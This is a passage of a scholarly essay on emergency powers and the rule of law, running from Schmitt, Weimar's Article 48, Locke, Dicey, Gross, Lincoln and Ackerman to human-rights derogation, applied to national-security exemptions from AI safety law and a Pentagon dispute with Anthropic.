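Schmitt argues that legal rules depend on normal conditions. A judge who applies a law on public meetings assumes that the courts are open, that the police follow orders and that most people obey most laws. In a civil war, all of these assumptions may fail. Officials who keep applying the usual rules will then get haphazard results, and may prevent anyone from ending the war. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos," Schmitt writes, so somebody has to restore normal conditions before the rules can work again.

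Legislators also cannot provide for the emergency in advance, because they cannot know what form it will take or how a government could end it. A constitution can at most name who should act. No rule determines that person's decision that an exception exists or the measures he chooses. Schmitt concludes that he is the sovereign if nobody can check him. He stands outside the ordinary legal order but still belongs to it, because he decides whether to suspend the constitution.

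Schmitt found the same idea in Bodin, who held that a prince must normally keep his promises to the estates (the assemblies representing his subjects) but may break those promises when necessity is urgent. Bodin reasoned that if the prince had to ask the estates' permission first, they would sometimes be ruling him.

Liberal constitutions try to contain emergency powers with time limits, lists of permitted measures and supervision by other bodies. Schmitt thought these devices made the question of sovereignty less pressing without removing it. Modern waivers and sunset clauses work the same way, so his objection applies to AI law too. Suppose AI agents attacked a country's power grid, and the only way to stop them was to seize several private data centres within the hour. Even if no statute authorised the seizure, a minister would probably order it, and few citizens would want him to wait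 for a vote.

### From incomplete rules to a sovereign

The power-grid example shows only that somebody needs discretion. Schmitt must also show that this discretion has no legal limits and that a single authority holds all of it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt overlooks norms of competence, which are rules about who may decide a question rather than what the answer should be. A legal system can use them to settle who resolves a doubtful case, even if that person sometimes gets it wrong. Schmitt's implicit reply is that no legal rule works without normal conditions. But many Western democracies may have nobody who could successfully suspend the whole of the law, and they plainly have legal systems. So Schmitt must mean that laws lose their legitimacy when no sovereign guarantees normal conditions, not that a legal system cannot exist without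 such a sovereign. The claim about legitimacy is much easier to dispute.

In his introduction, Schwab divides the sovereign's work into deciding whether an exception exists, what to do about it, and whether order has returned. Schmitt gives all three decisions to one authority, but his premises do not require this. A constitution can let a president declare an emergency and let parliament end it. Legislators can also ban torture, require human control of nuclear weapons, or set the date on which a power lapses without foreseeing any particular emergency. Carl Friedrich and David Dyzenhaus, among others, have argued that emergency power can stay within the law.

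Schmitt could answer that the forbidden act may one day be the only way to save the state. That may be true, but it is a prediction about rare events and no longer follows from the nature of rules. A legislature could accept the prediction and still keep the ban, because officials will probably believe they face such a case far more often than they do.

People in a divided society, like the one Schmitt wrote in, disagree about what counts as normal. Whoever decides on the exception therefore has to side with one group's idea of normal life, and may have to impose it on the others by force.

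### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

A year before *Political Theology*, Schmitt published *Die Diktatur*, a history of dictatorship that distinguished two kinds. A commissarial dictator restores order so that the existing constitution can work again. The model was the Roman dictator, who was formally appointed for a limited time. A sovereign dictator uses the crisis to abolish the constitution and create a new one, as the French revolutionary governments did in the name of the people.

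Schmitt placed the president of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, in the commissarial group. Under Article 48 of the constitution, the president could take "necessary measures" to restore public security and order, with the army's help if required. He could also temporarily suspend seven listed articles protecting rights such as personal liberty, free speech and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, which could revoke his measures by a simple majority.

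Most constitutional lawyers thought the president could set aside only the seven articles listed in Article 48. Schmitt disagreed. He traced the clause's two sentences to different committees of the constituent assembly, and argued that the list limited only which basic rights the president could suspend, not his other powers. In *Political Theology* he wrote that Article 48 "grants unlimited power", with parliament controlling only whether the emergency continued. But he held that the president could only suspend the constitution, not abolish it.

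Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president, used the article 136 times, both against uprisings and to manage the economy. In January 1924 the government relied on it to abolish the traditional jury in order to save money. Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, went further in July 1930, when he enacted Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's finance bill by emergency decree after the Reichstag had rejected it. The Reichstag revoked the decree by 236 votes to 221, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day.

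After that, emergency decrees gradually replaced legislation. In 1930 the Reichstag sat on 94 days and passed 98 laws, while Hindenburg issued 5 decrees under Article 48. In 1932 it sat on 13 days and passed 5 laws, and he issued 60 decrees. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg used this power, which was meant to restore the constitution, to suspend personal liberty, free speech and other basic rights. Adolf Hitler, chancellor for less than a month, used the decree to arrest his opponents and based further decrees on it for years, which helped to destroy the constitution.

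In 1932, Schmitt urged Hindenburg to use his full powers to save the state. He also argued that only parties committed to the constitution deserved an equal chance of governing, which would have excluded the Nazis and the Communists. Schwab therefore presents him as a defender of the republic. After 1933, however, Schmitt sided with the Nazis, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, and worked to purge German law of Jewish influence. Scholars still dispute whether his ideas or his ambition led him to support the regime.

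The history of Article 48 weakens Schmitt's argument, though his own conduct does not refute it. A commissarial dictator differs from a sovereign one largely in what he intends, and an outsider who doubts those intentions has no way to enforce the distinction. Naudé's conditions for a *coup d'État* had the same defect.

In July 1930 a majority of the Reichstag used its legal control over the president's emergency powers. The control failed because the president could dissolve the Reichstag after it overruled him, and because parliament had never passed the law that was supposed to set out the details of his power. A follower of Schmitt might answer that Weimar proves legal controls are useless, but both faults are matters of drafting. The French constitution of 1958, for example, forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while he holds emergency powers. Better drafting might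 not have saved Weimar, where successive chancellors could not find a majority, but a sovereign's decision did not cure that political failure either.

### Posner and Vermeule: courts and legislatures come too late

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule set aside Schmitt's legal philosophy and keep his observation that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. They compare the American government's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, and find much the same sequence in both.

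Legislators have little reason to prepare for a crisis, because the danger is uncertain and no bloc of them gains from acting. After a scandal they sometimes pass laws to restrain the executive, as Congress did after Watergate, but public anger fades and later Congresses do not enforce those laws. When a crisis comes, officials act first, by stretching the meaning of old laws. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed only loans, by structuring what was in effect a purchase as a loan. After September 11 the Bush administration pursued al-Qaeda's money partly under a 1977 act that Congress had passed to restrict the president's power to seize property.

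The executive then asks for new powers and gets most of them. In 2001 the White House wanted authority to use force against terrorism in general, but Congress limited the authority to those connected with the attacks. The Patriot Act widened the government's powers of investigation, but House Republicans forced a sunset provision into it. In 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to spend on bad mortgage assets, without court review. Congress rejected one version of the bill, then added oversight and released the money in stages. It also gave the Treasury powers the department had not requested. Posner and Vermeule argue that legislators give way because the public will not accept inaction, the executive's plan is the obvious starting point, and nobody wants the blame for blocking it.

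Judges rule even later, usually after the measure has worked or failed. They also know less than the officials do and fear that the public will see them as obstructing the emergency response. So they review the measure in form but with little rigour. Posner and Vermeule, borrowing a term from Dyzenhaus, call this a "grey hole" and think American cases since 2001 mostly fit the description.

Their argument is better than Schmitt's because facts could refute it. They accept that they would have been wrong if Congress had rejected the bailout altogether, or had responded to September 11 with a law restricting the president in future emergencies. But their argument passes this test too easily. By their own account, Congress pushed back substantially in all three cases. They call its role marginal because each time the president ended up with far more power than before the crisis. Someone who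 instead compared the result with the president's original request would see that Congress cut it back within days or weeks, sometimes adding an end date.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule argue that law does little to restrain presidents, and that elections and reputation keep them from doing as they like. A review in Law & Liberty quotes their claim that politics and public opinion "at least block the most lurid forms of executive abuse". Their comparison of the two crises gives this some support. After September 11, a popular President Bush claimed constitutional powers that let him defy statutes. By 2008 he had lost much of his credibility, and he deferred to Congress.

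Posner, in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, says many readers misread the book as claiming that presidents have unlimited power. He notes that most of the growth in presidential power came from Congress's own delegations, which Congress can still formally withdraw. He prefers action to gridlock, and expects any new restraints on the presidency to erode as those of the 1970s did. His denial that presidential power is unlimited brings him somewhat closer to critics such as Mortenson, who argues in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* that law sets real limits on how officials can interpret their powers.

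Reputation is a weaker check than Posner and Vermeule suggest. A reviewer for the Mises Institute objects that even if voters can tell whether a president is sincere, a sincere president can still be badly mistaken. The reviewer also disputes their example of Roosevelt appointing two supposed opponents, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, to high office, because Roosevelt had made sure that both supported his policies. A writer at Law & Liberty doubts that public opinion can hold back an enthusiastic executive at all.

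Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI. Voters cannot punish a government for a use of AI that they never hear about, and under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act nobody has to tell them. Voters also judge several years of government at once, so one faulty targeting system is unlikely to decide an election.

Posner and Vermeule's argument also depends on urgency. The legislators who wrote the AI Act's exclusion negotiated for about three years and were not responding to an attack or a market crash. The pressures that led Congress to hand over power within weeks therefore do not explain this permanent exemption. Posner and Vermeule's point about judges' limited knowledge applies better to the AI Act. A judge reviewing a classified model's test results would be in at least as weak a position as one who had to price bad mortgage assets.

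### How governments defend broad AI exemptions

The AI Act excludes national security on jurisdictional grounds, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. A government can also argue that its own ministers and parliament know the threats the country faces and will take the blame if its security service fails.

The governments rely on a treaty to settle who decides. Schmitt's critics cite this kind of rule, a norm of competence, against him, so the governments' argument does not draw on his.

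Some governments wanted more than the argument from national competence over security can support. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation by the news organisations Investigate Europe and EU Observer, based on more than 100 documents. It found that France led a campaign to loosen the AI Act's bans for police and border agencies, with support from Italy, Hungary, Sweden and several other states. Among other things, France and others wanted to let those agencies use systems that infer people's emotions. National competence is a poor justification for this, because the Act does regulate the police. The governments would have to show that the police need such systems.

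When necessity is the reason for an exemption, legislators can write a narrower one, as the Act already does. In exceptional situations, such as a threat to public security, a national authority may allow the use of a high-risk system before the required assessment is complete, but the assessment must still be done.

The US Department of Defense, which President Trump renamed the Department of War by executive order, makes one argument about speed and another about democracy. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told its leaders to approach risk "as if we were at war" and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means AI that does not fully follow its users' intentions. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models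 without company policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also ordered officials to set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

The democratic argument became prominent in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the label in September (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to any company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed guardrails, but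 wanted them tuned to lawful military uses.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but still wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026).

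Commentators outside government have developed the accountability argument. Leamer (2026), in an opinion piece for The Washington Times, notes that the makers of radar, jet engines and GPS never had a veto over how the armed forces used them. He argues that elected leaders bear responsibility for the use of force and answer to voters, while contractors do not. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the case. He grants that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business. But he argues that it cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", and that such a veto puts operations at risk even if the company never intends sabotage.

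The comparison with jet engines is only partly right. An engine maker does not choose the air force's targets, but it does specify the temperature at which the engine fails. If an AI company bars a use because its model is too unreliable for it, the restriction is closer to an engineering limit than to a veto. Leamer and Thayer have a stronger case when a company bars surveillance that its model could perform reliably.

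Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, none of these people claims a power to suspend the law. Michael defers to what Congress has passed, and Leamer wants Congress to take part in the debate. Thayer criticised an August ruling against the department but agreed with the judge that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. Leamer's reliance on voters is closer to Posner and Vermeule's view, but they believe Congress usually acts too late. If they are right, leaving Congress to set the limits on military AI may mean having few limits until something has gone wrong.

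The department's own lawyers will often be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and perhaps the only ones if the use is secret. Some of the most important limits are not in statute, such as the requirement of human judgement over autonomous weapons, which comes from a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite. Parnell's assurance described what the department wanted in February 2026, and it does not bind his successors.

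The democratic argument, that nobody elected Anthropic, supports freeing the department from a supplier's rules, but not from an AI safety statute enacted by an elected Congress. To resist a testing duty in such a statute, the department would have to rely on Hegseth's other argument, that delay is more dangerous than a faulty model. This may be true of some systems, such as a defence against an attack already under way. It is much less plausible for software that schedules repairs, which the department could test for a month with little military risk.

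## The view that officials may break the law and must then answer for it

Officials who cannot wait for a safety test could break the rule, admit it, and let others decide whether to punish them, so they do not need an exemption in advance. John Locke, Thomas Jefferson and the present-day law professor Oren Gross have all defended some version of this view. Like Schmitt, they accept that a government must sometimes act against the law, but they hold that others can still judge whoever does so.

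### Locke's prerogative

Locke called this power prerogative. In chapter 14 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15*, he defines it as a power to use one's own judgement for the good of the people, "without the prescription of the law and sometimes even against it". He thought it necessary because a legislature does not always sit, is too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee every accident. He added that rigid obedience to the law can do harm, as when the only way to stop a fire from spreading is to pull down an innocent man's house next door.

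The ruler holds this power in trust, so an act that serves his own interest at the people's expense is not prerogative. For the same reason, Locke denies that the people take anything from a prince when they limit his discretion by statute. He does not say whether the prince may then break one of those statutes if he decides that the public good requires it, though his definition seems to allow him to.

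Locke thought that people would seldom quarrel over prerogative while a ruler used it tolerably well, and that any dispute would be easy to settle by asking whether the act tended to their good or harm. But he offers no court to settle it. He says "there can be no judge on earth" between a legislature and an executive who decides when it meets. The people can only "appeal to Heaven", which in Locke means resistance, by force if necessary. He says this will not cause constant disorder, because people will not resist until a majority feels the wrong and is weary of it. The threat of resistance may deter a tyrant, but it does little for a single prisoner whom most people have never heard of.

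Locke also noticed that good rulers create a problem, because the people trust a wise prince and let him go beyond the law, and his successors then cite what he did as a right of the office. He repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to liberty.

### Jefferson on acting at one's own peril

Jefferson dealt with the individual officer, whom Locke had mostly ignored. John Colvin asked him whether people in high office must sometimes go beyond the law. He replied in *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* (1810) that obeying written law is a high duty but not the highest, since a nation that perished by obeying its laws would lose those laws too. He gave the example of George Washington, who turned his cannon on a citizen's house at the battle of Germantown because the enemy was firing from it.

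Jefferson then considered a harder case, in which the president could have bought the Floridas at a reasonable price in 1805, but Congress had not voted the money and would not meet for three weeks. Jefferson thought the president should probably wait. But if the president knew that one obstructive congressman would delay the vote until the seller changed his mind, he should buy the land and trust Congress to forgive him. This extended necessity from a battle to a land purchase at a good price, and an editor's introduction to the *Letter to John B. Colvin* observes that the example no longer seems to be about self-preservation.

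Colvin's question concerned General James Wilkinson, who had arrested supposed allies of former vice president Aaron Burr in New Orleans and sent them to the capital, although the law gave them a right to trial in the territory. Jefferson argued that the public must judge Wilkinson by what he knew at the time. Wilkinson expected a British fleet, while the government in Washington knew that none was coming. This standard protects an honest officer from hindsight, but it could also protect one who never checked his information. Jefferson had been president when the arrests happened, so he was partly defending his own administration.

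Jefferson's argument did not cover petty duties, or cases where there was time to act legally. The officer had to draw the line "at his own peril" and accept the judgement of his country. In Jefferson's best example, a modest one, his government bought military supplies without an appropriation after a British warship fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake* in 1807. It then explained itself to Congress, and Congress approved.

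### Dicey on acts of indemnity

The British Parliament gave this kind of approval through acts of indemnity, statutes that free people from liability for breaches of the law they have already committed. Dicey wrote in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, a standard English textbook first published in 1885, that such an act "legalises illegality". He thought that ministers who needed more power during an invasion or insurrection should have Parliament convened at once. Until it met, they should do whatever was necessary, even at the risk of breaking the law, and rely on Parliament to protect them later.

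In Dicey's main example, Parliament in 1794 suspended the right of people held on suspicion of treason to demand trial or release, and it renewed the suspension every year until 1801. The suspension let the government keep suspects in prison but did not make a wrongful arrest lawful, so an innocent prisoner could sue the minister once the suspension expired. Parliament therefore passed an indemnity act in 1801 to protect those who had arrested and detained the suspects. On Dicey's reading, the act covered irregular arrests but would not have protected an official who had extorted money from a prisoner or treated him with reckless cruelty.

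Officials could not know in advance how generous Parliament would be. Dicey called their relief "prospective and uncertain" and thought that public suspicion of serious abuse might make an indemnity hard to get. Any indemnity Parliament passed was an ordinary statute, and judges decided what it covered.

### Gross's extra-legal measures model

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, turned these older ideas into the extra-legal measures model. For example, suppose a statute forbids any agency to connect an untested AI system to a live network. Attackers begin shutting down hospital computers, and the director of a cyber-defence agency has an untested system that might stop them.

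In Gross's model, the statute contains no exception for this emergency, and no government lawyer reinterprets the word "testing" to create one. The director connects the system knowing that doing so is illegal. She then has to publicly admit what she did and that it was illegal, and explain why she thought it necessary. The public then decides, directly or through its institutions. Voters and legislators can remove her or her minister, a prosecutor can charge her, and a jury can convict her. If they think she was right, the prosecutor can decline the case, the jury can acquit, the president can pardon her, or the legislature can pass an indemnity act.

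Approval excuses the director but does not change the statute, so the next director who wants to skip a test will face the same ban and the same risk. Gross argues that not knowing the verdict makes it riskier for officials to act outside the law, so they should do it only when they believe the danger is grave enough to justify the risk to themselves. He concedes that acting outside the law may be "a little wrong", but thinks it can preserve the constitutional order and its basic principles. He fears that a government which always finds a legal basis for its emergency measures will gradually change the law for ordinary times too.

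### Lincoln and habeas corpus

Abraham Lincoln's actions in 1861 are the usual American test of this view, and they fit Gross's model only in part. A writ of habeas corpus is a court order that requires a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. The US Constitution allows the writ to be suspended during a rebellion or invasion when public safety requires it, but does not specify who may suspend it.

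Confederate forces took Fort Sumter on 13 April. Two days later Lincoln called Congress into special session, but set the date for 4 July. In the meantime he called out the militia, blockaded southern ports and enlarged the army and navy. On 27 April he authorised General Winfield Scott to suspend the writ of habeas corpus along the military line between Philadelphia and Washington. Dicey would have wanted Congress to meet sooner. For eleven weeks Lincoln was close to the position Locke had described, in which an executive holds extraordinary power while the legislature waits for him to summon it.

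In May, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Marylander suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, but the fort's commander refused to produce the prisoner. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, because the suspension clause is in Article I of the Constitution. *Lincoln, Union Defense Attorney* quotes his statement that this article "has not the slightest reference to the Executive department". Taney had no force to carry out his ruling, and Lincoln did not change course.

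Lincoln answered him before Congress on 4 July. The political scientist Jeremy Bailey, introducing Lincoln's *Message to Congress in Special Session* (1861), separates two arguments. The first was that the Constitution must have provided for a rebellion that broke out while Congress was away, so the president could suspend the writ himself. The second was that his oath allowed him to violate one law to save all the rest. Only the second fits Gross's model, and Lincoln used it as a fallback, since he denied that suspending the writ broke any law. He was franker about enlarging the army and navy, telling Congress that he had taken those steps "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them.

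In August, Congress approved his orders on the army, navy and militia but did not mention habeas corpus. Congress waited until March 1863 to pass a statute authorising the president to suspend the writ for the rest of the rebellion. The statute also required the government to give judges lists of its civilian prisoners and release those whom a grand jury did not indict. Officers facing criminal charges or lawsuits from former prisoners could plead the president's order as a defence. A Michigan Law Review study, *Indemnity Act of 1863*, calls this protection the "inevitable sequel" of the suspension, because officers would otherwise have faced the normal consequences of invading people's rights. Congress amended the law in 1866, the year the Supreme Court ruled on military trials of civilians in *Ex parte Milligan*.

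Lincoln acted openly and explained himself within ten weeks of his order, and voters judged him when they re-elected him in 1864. But Congress worded the 1863 statute to leave open whether he had needed permission in 1861. A later president could therefore cite Lincoln's suspension as proof of a presidential power, even though on Taney's view it was a breach that Congress had forgiven. Locke had warned that later rulers could use a good prince's example in this way.

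### Why not simply write an exemption?

If the hospitals' defenders had worked under a clause like Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the director would not have broken a safety rule by connecting her untested system. She would have had nothing to confess, and could have done the same the following week to save money. Gross's model keeps the ban in force for security agencies, so testing remains the norm and someone has to explain any decision to skip it.

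Gross's model also rightly puts the burden on the director, who has to persuade the public that she was justified, whereas an exclusion leaves outsiders to discover a use and challenge it. Even the waivers in the 2024 US framework did not go this far, because the officer who granted one was using a lawful power and risked little by using it too often.

This view only makes sense for rare decisions. Officials cannot break the law every day and answer for it each time, so if a testing rule is unworkable for routine military software, legislators should change the rule. Jefferson's exclusion of petty duties leads to the same conclusion.

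### Forgiveness and punishment in practice

Officials have good historical reason to expect forgiveness. Dicey insisted that indemnity was uncertain, yet he reported that Parliament had consistently passed an indemnity act after any long suspension of habeas corpus. He admitted that a suspension, combined with the prospect of indemnity, gave the government arbitrary power. If officials can count on approval, the personal risk that Gross relies on mostly disappears. Posner and Vermeule's account of Congress also suggests that legislators who did not dare to block a measure during a crisis are unlikely to punish its author later.

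The legislators who forgive officials may also not represent the people those officials harmed. After Governor Edward Eyre put down a rebellion in Jamaica in 1865 with hundreds of killings, the island's House of Assembly tried to free him from all liability. Dicey contrasted its act with the moderate one of 1801. Natal, a British colony in southern Africa where nearly all the voters were white, passed an indemnity act after the suppression of a Zulu rising in 1906. Keith's *Responsible government in the Dominions* records that when an appellant took his case to London the next year, the Privy Council replied that the act settled the question and that it could not consider whether the act was wise. A legislature would be no better a judge of whether to forgive surveillance of an unpopular minority.

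Fear of punishment can have bad effects too. Keith thought Natal's government refused to end martial law before its indemnity act was in place partly because it feared lawsuits. Dicey gives an example from safety regulation. British law required the Board of Trade to detain ships too unsafe to sail, but shipowners sued the board and its officers, sometimes successfully, even when nobody accused the defendants of malice or negligence. Jurors sympathised with the owners. People said that the result had made the law on detaining ships useless. A regulator who had to order a dangerous AI model offline within an hour might also hesitate for fear of being sued.

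Senior officials often face less risk of punishment than their subordinates, although Dicey's scheme assumes that an ordinary court can try anyone who breaks the law, from a minister to a constable. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for many of their official acts. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes. The threat of prison is then weakest for the person who gives the order, and the public has to rely on elections and impeachment.

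Secrecy is the most serious objection because others cannot judge an illegal act they never learn about. Naudé wanted the public kept ignorant, whereas Gross needs the official to disclose the act. But someone who has broken a law for the sake of the state can easily decide that silence also serves the state. The duty to confess therefore works only if other people are likely to find out anyway, for example through a log that the agency cannot alter or an inspector who can enter without notice.

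### What the director would have to disclose

A truthful account gives the public enough to judge most breaches of the law, but not a skipped safety test, because the test would have produced the evidence they need. If the director connects her system and the hospitals recover, she may have chosen well or been lucky. She would have to name the system and its version, the rule she broke, the date, and everyone who approved the decision. She would also have to set out what she knew that night, including any warnings from engineers and any quicker test she could have run. Then somebody outside her agency would have to test the same version and report the results, including any damage the system did to the hospitals' networks.

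If the rule is a duty to report, the director breaks it by staying silent, and she cannot admit the breach without revealing something. At a minimum, she would have to announce that she was withholding a report, what kind of report it was, and when it would be released. She could file the full text with a judge or an inspector on the day of her decision, so that nobody could rewrite it later to suit the outcome. An official who will not disclose even that the report exists is claiming an exemption, even if she intends to confess later.

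A legislative committee could examine in private the details that would help the next attacker. The public should still learn that the agency broke the rule and what the committee decided. Private review is weaker than the public judgement Gross had in mind, since a committee may hear only the agency's side. The committee would need its own technical staff and the power to refer the director to a prosecutor, or her confession would carry no risk.

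## The view that emergency power can be kept inside the law

Unlike Gross, other theorists think a legislature can plan for the cyber-defence director's emergency in advance and still control what she does, though they disagree about how. Clinton Rossiter and Bruce Ackerman wanted a separate legal regime that someone must activate and that later expires. David Dyzenhaus thinks law easily loses its effect under such regimes, so the ordinary principles of legality should apply in emergencies too.

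### The Roman dictatorship

The usual model for a separate regime is the Roman Republic, whose dictatorship Ackerman (2004) describes in *The Emergency Constitution*. In a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary heads of government, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so both had reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator took office to put down a revolt or repel an attack, and he held the power of life and death. But the Senate controlled his money, and he could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. His term lasted six months at most, and nobody could renew it.

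Ackerman counts about ninety Roman dictators in three hundred years. None overstayed the six-month limit, and none named another dictator on leaving. (Sulla and Julius Caesar came later, reviving the title in the first century BC without that limit.) Ackerman does not want to copy the office, since it would be odd for a modern democracy to replace an experienced leader just when a crisis began.

The philosopher Giorgio Agamben thinks the Roman comparison is misleading, and Dyzenhaus agrees in *The Constitution of Law*. In their view, a dictator is subject only to the limits he himself thinks necessary, and so to none. This is fair about what a Roman dictator could do to a suspected rebel, but less fair about his term and budget, whose limits did not depend on his opinion.

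### Friedrich's test and Rossiter's conditions

In *Constitutional Reason of State: The Survival of the Constitutional Order* (1957), the German-American political scientist Carl Friedrich kept the idea of reason of state but changed what it protects. Where Richelieu had asked whether an act preserved the state, Friedrich asked whether it preserved a constitutional order. The purpose of such an order is to protect the dignity and convictions of the people who live under it, so a government that tortures dissenters to save it destroys what it meant to defend. Friedrich had earlier been less wary of emergency power and, according to Turner's *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"*, had defended the use of Article 48 in 1930.

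Friedrich's test clearly rules out cancelling an election. It is less useful when an intelligence agency wants to skip a bias test, because no single skipped test will destroy a constitution. In an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Friedrich's book, Miller (1986) complained that American law had no criteria for deciding when an official had validly invoked reason of state, and added that the Supreme Court had not defined "national security".

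In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Rossiter had already proposed eleven criteria for keeping a dictatorship constitutional. He studied emergency government in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that no democracy could survive if it ruled out dictatorship altogether. Under his criteria, a government should begin a dictatorship only when it is indispensable to preserving the state and its constitution, and should arrange from the start for it to end. The people who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or ends. While it lasts, every act needs a legal basis, should go no further than the crisis demands and should have no permanent effect. The government should be a coalition, and its members must answer for what they did. The dictatorship must end when the crisis does, and the country should then return as fully as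 possible to how it was governed before.

Lincoln, whom Rossiter called the greatest of constitutional dictators, did not meet these conditions, because he had appointed himself. Rossiter could only reply that Lincoln had no alternative. Dyzenhaus concludes that the conditions do not bind a dictator, because some are judgements about necessity, which the dictator makes for himself, and the others are laws that he could suspend along with the rest of the constitution.

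This objection is partly right, because a dictator can defy any law. But if a rule gives a decision to somebody else, that person can refuse him. If he acts anyway, soldiers and officials can see that he is defying the law, and they have to choose whom to obey. A rule that only limits him to what is necessary has neither effect.

William Quirk, who introduced a 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, saw a different problem. Most of the conditions assume that normal life will soon return, but the war on terrorism had no foreseeable end. AI poses the same problem, since nobody expects advanced AI to stop being a security concern.

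### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman designed his scheme for dangers that recur. He argued that terrorists can kill many people but cannot replace the government of an established democracy, so the government does not need unlimited power. It does need to reassure the public by visibly acting to prevent a second attack, so he would let it detain suspects temporarily without the usual evidence. He worried more about the powers the government would keep afterwards.

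Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of legislators extended it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. After about half a year, 21 opponents in a chamber of 100 could end the emergency. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact figures.

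The rising threshold allows for legislators who dare not vote against emergency powers just after an attack. They can support the powers twice and then vote against renewing them again. The threshold also gives a president who will soon need the opposition's votes a reason to use the powers with restraint. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority of the seats on the committees that receive the government's intelligence, so that they would have this information when they voted. By contrast, a simple majority can renew Israel's state of emergency every year, and the country has been under one since its creation.

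Ackerman admits that officials may use emergency powers more often once the law provides them. But he thinks going without them is worse, because judges tend to permit abuses during a crisis and regret them decades later, and that pattern is tolerable only if crises are rare. He also rejects Gross's solution because he fears that officials who treat lawbreaking during a panic as a virtue may stir up the panic to stay in power.

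Dyzenhaus points out that Ackerman relies on the courts to denounce a president who ignores the required votes, although Ackerman began from the premise that courts fail in emergencies. This matters less if the legislature can enforce the votes itself, for example through its control of the budget. A more practical difficulty for AI is that legislators could vote every two months on one detention power, but hardly on each of several hundred exempt software systems. They could vote on the exemption as a whole, provided that somebody reported to them how agencies had used it.

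### Derogation from human-rights treaties

The European Convention on Human Rights created a special regime of this kind in 1950. Article 15 lets a state temporarily suspend some treaty rights (derogation) in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and must respect its other international obligations. It must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it has done and why, and report again when the measures end. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, is similar but expressly requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially.

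Both treaties bar states from suspending a few rights, even in an emergency. A state may never torture or enslave people, or punish them for acts that were not crimes when they did them. Both treaties also protect the right to life, though the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant adds freedom of thought, conscience and religion, among other rights.

Neither treaty defines an emergency in any detail. Experts who met in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984 drafted more detailed rules, which became the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The principles are not binding, but they set unusually specific conditions. The danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory, and economic difficulty alone does not qualify. The authorities must assess each measure separately, and a measure is not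 strictly necessary if ordinary powers would be adequate. The legislature must review the need promptly and at intervals. People affected must have a remedy, and the government's own judgement "cannot be accepted as conclusive".

In its notice, the state must also name the provisions it is suspending, give the facts that led to its decision, state how long the emergency will last and describe the expected effect on rights. A state that fails to notify breaches its duty to the other parties and may lose the defences that derogation would have given it. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29* (2001) adds that restoring normal conditions must be the state's main objective.

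An AI safety law could adopt most of this procedure, but not the threshold. The Siracusa Principles require an actual or imminent danger, and "an apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. An agency that wants to skip a test because a rival country may overtake it in two years would not meet that standard. The director whose untested system might save a region's hospitals probably wouldn't either, because a regional outage does not threaten the life of the nation. A legislature could reasonably set a lower threshold for suspending a testing duty than for suspending the right to a trial. It would have less reason to drop the notice requirement, since giving notice takes very little effort.

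### Dyzenhaus on black holes and grey holes

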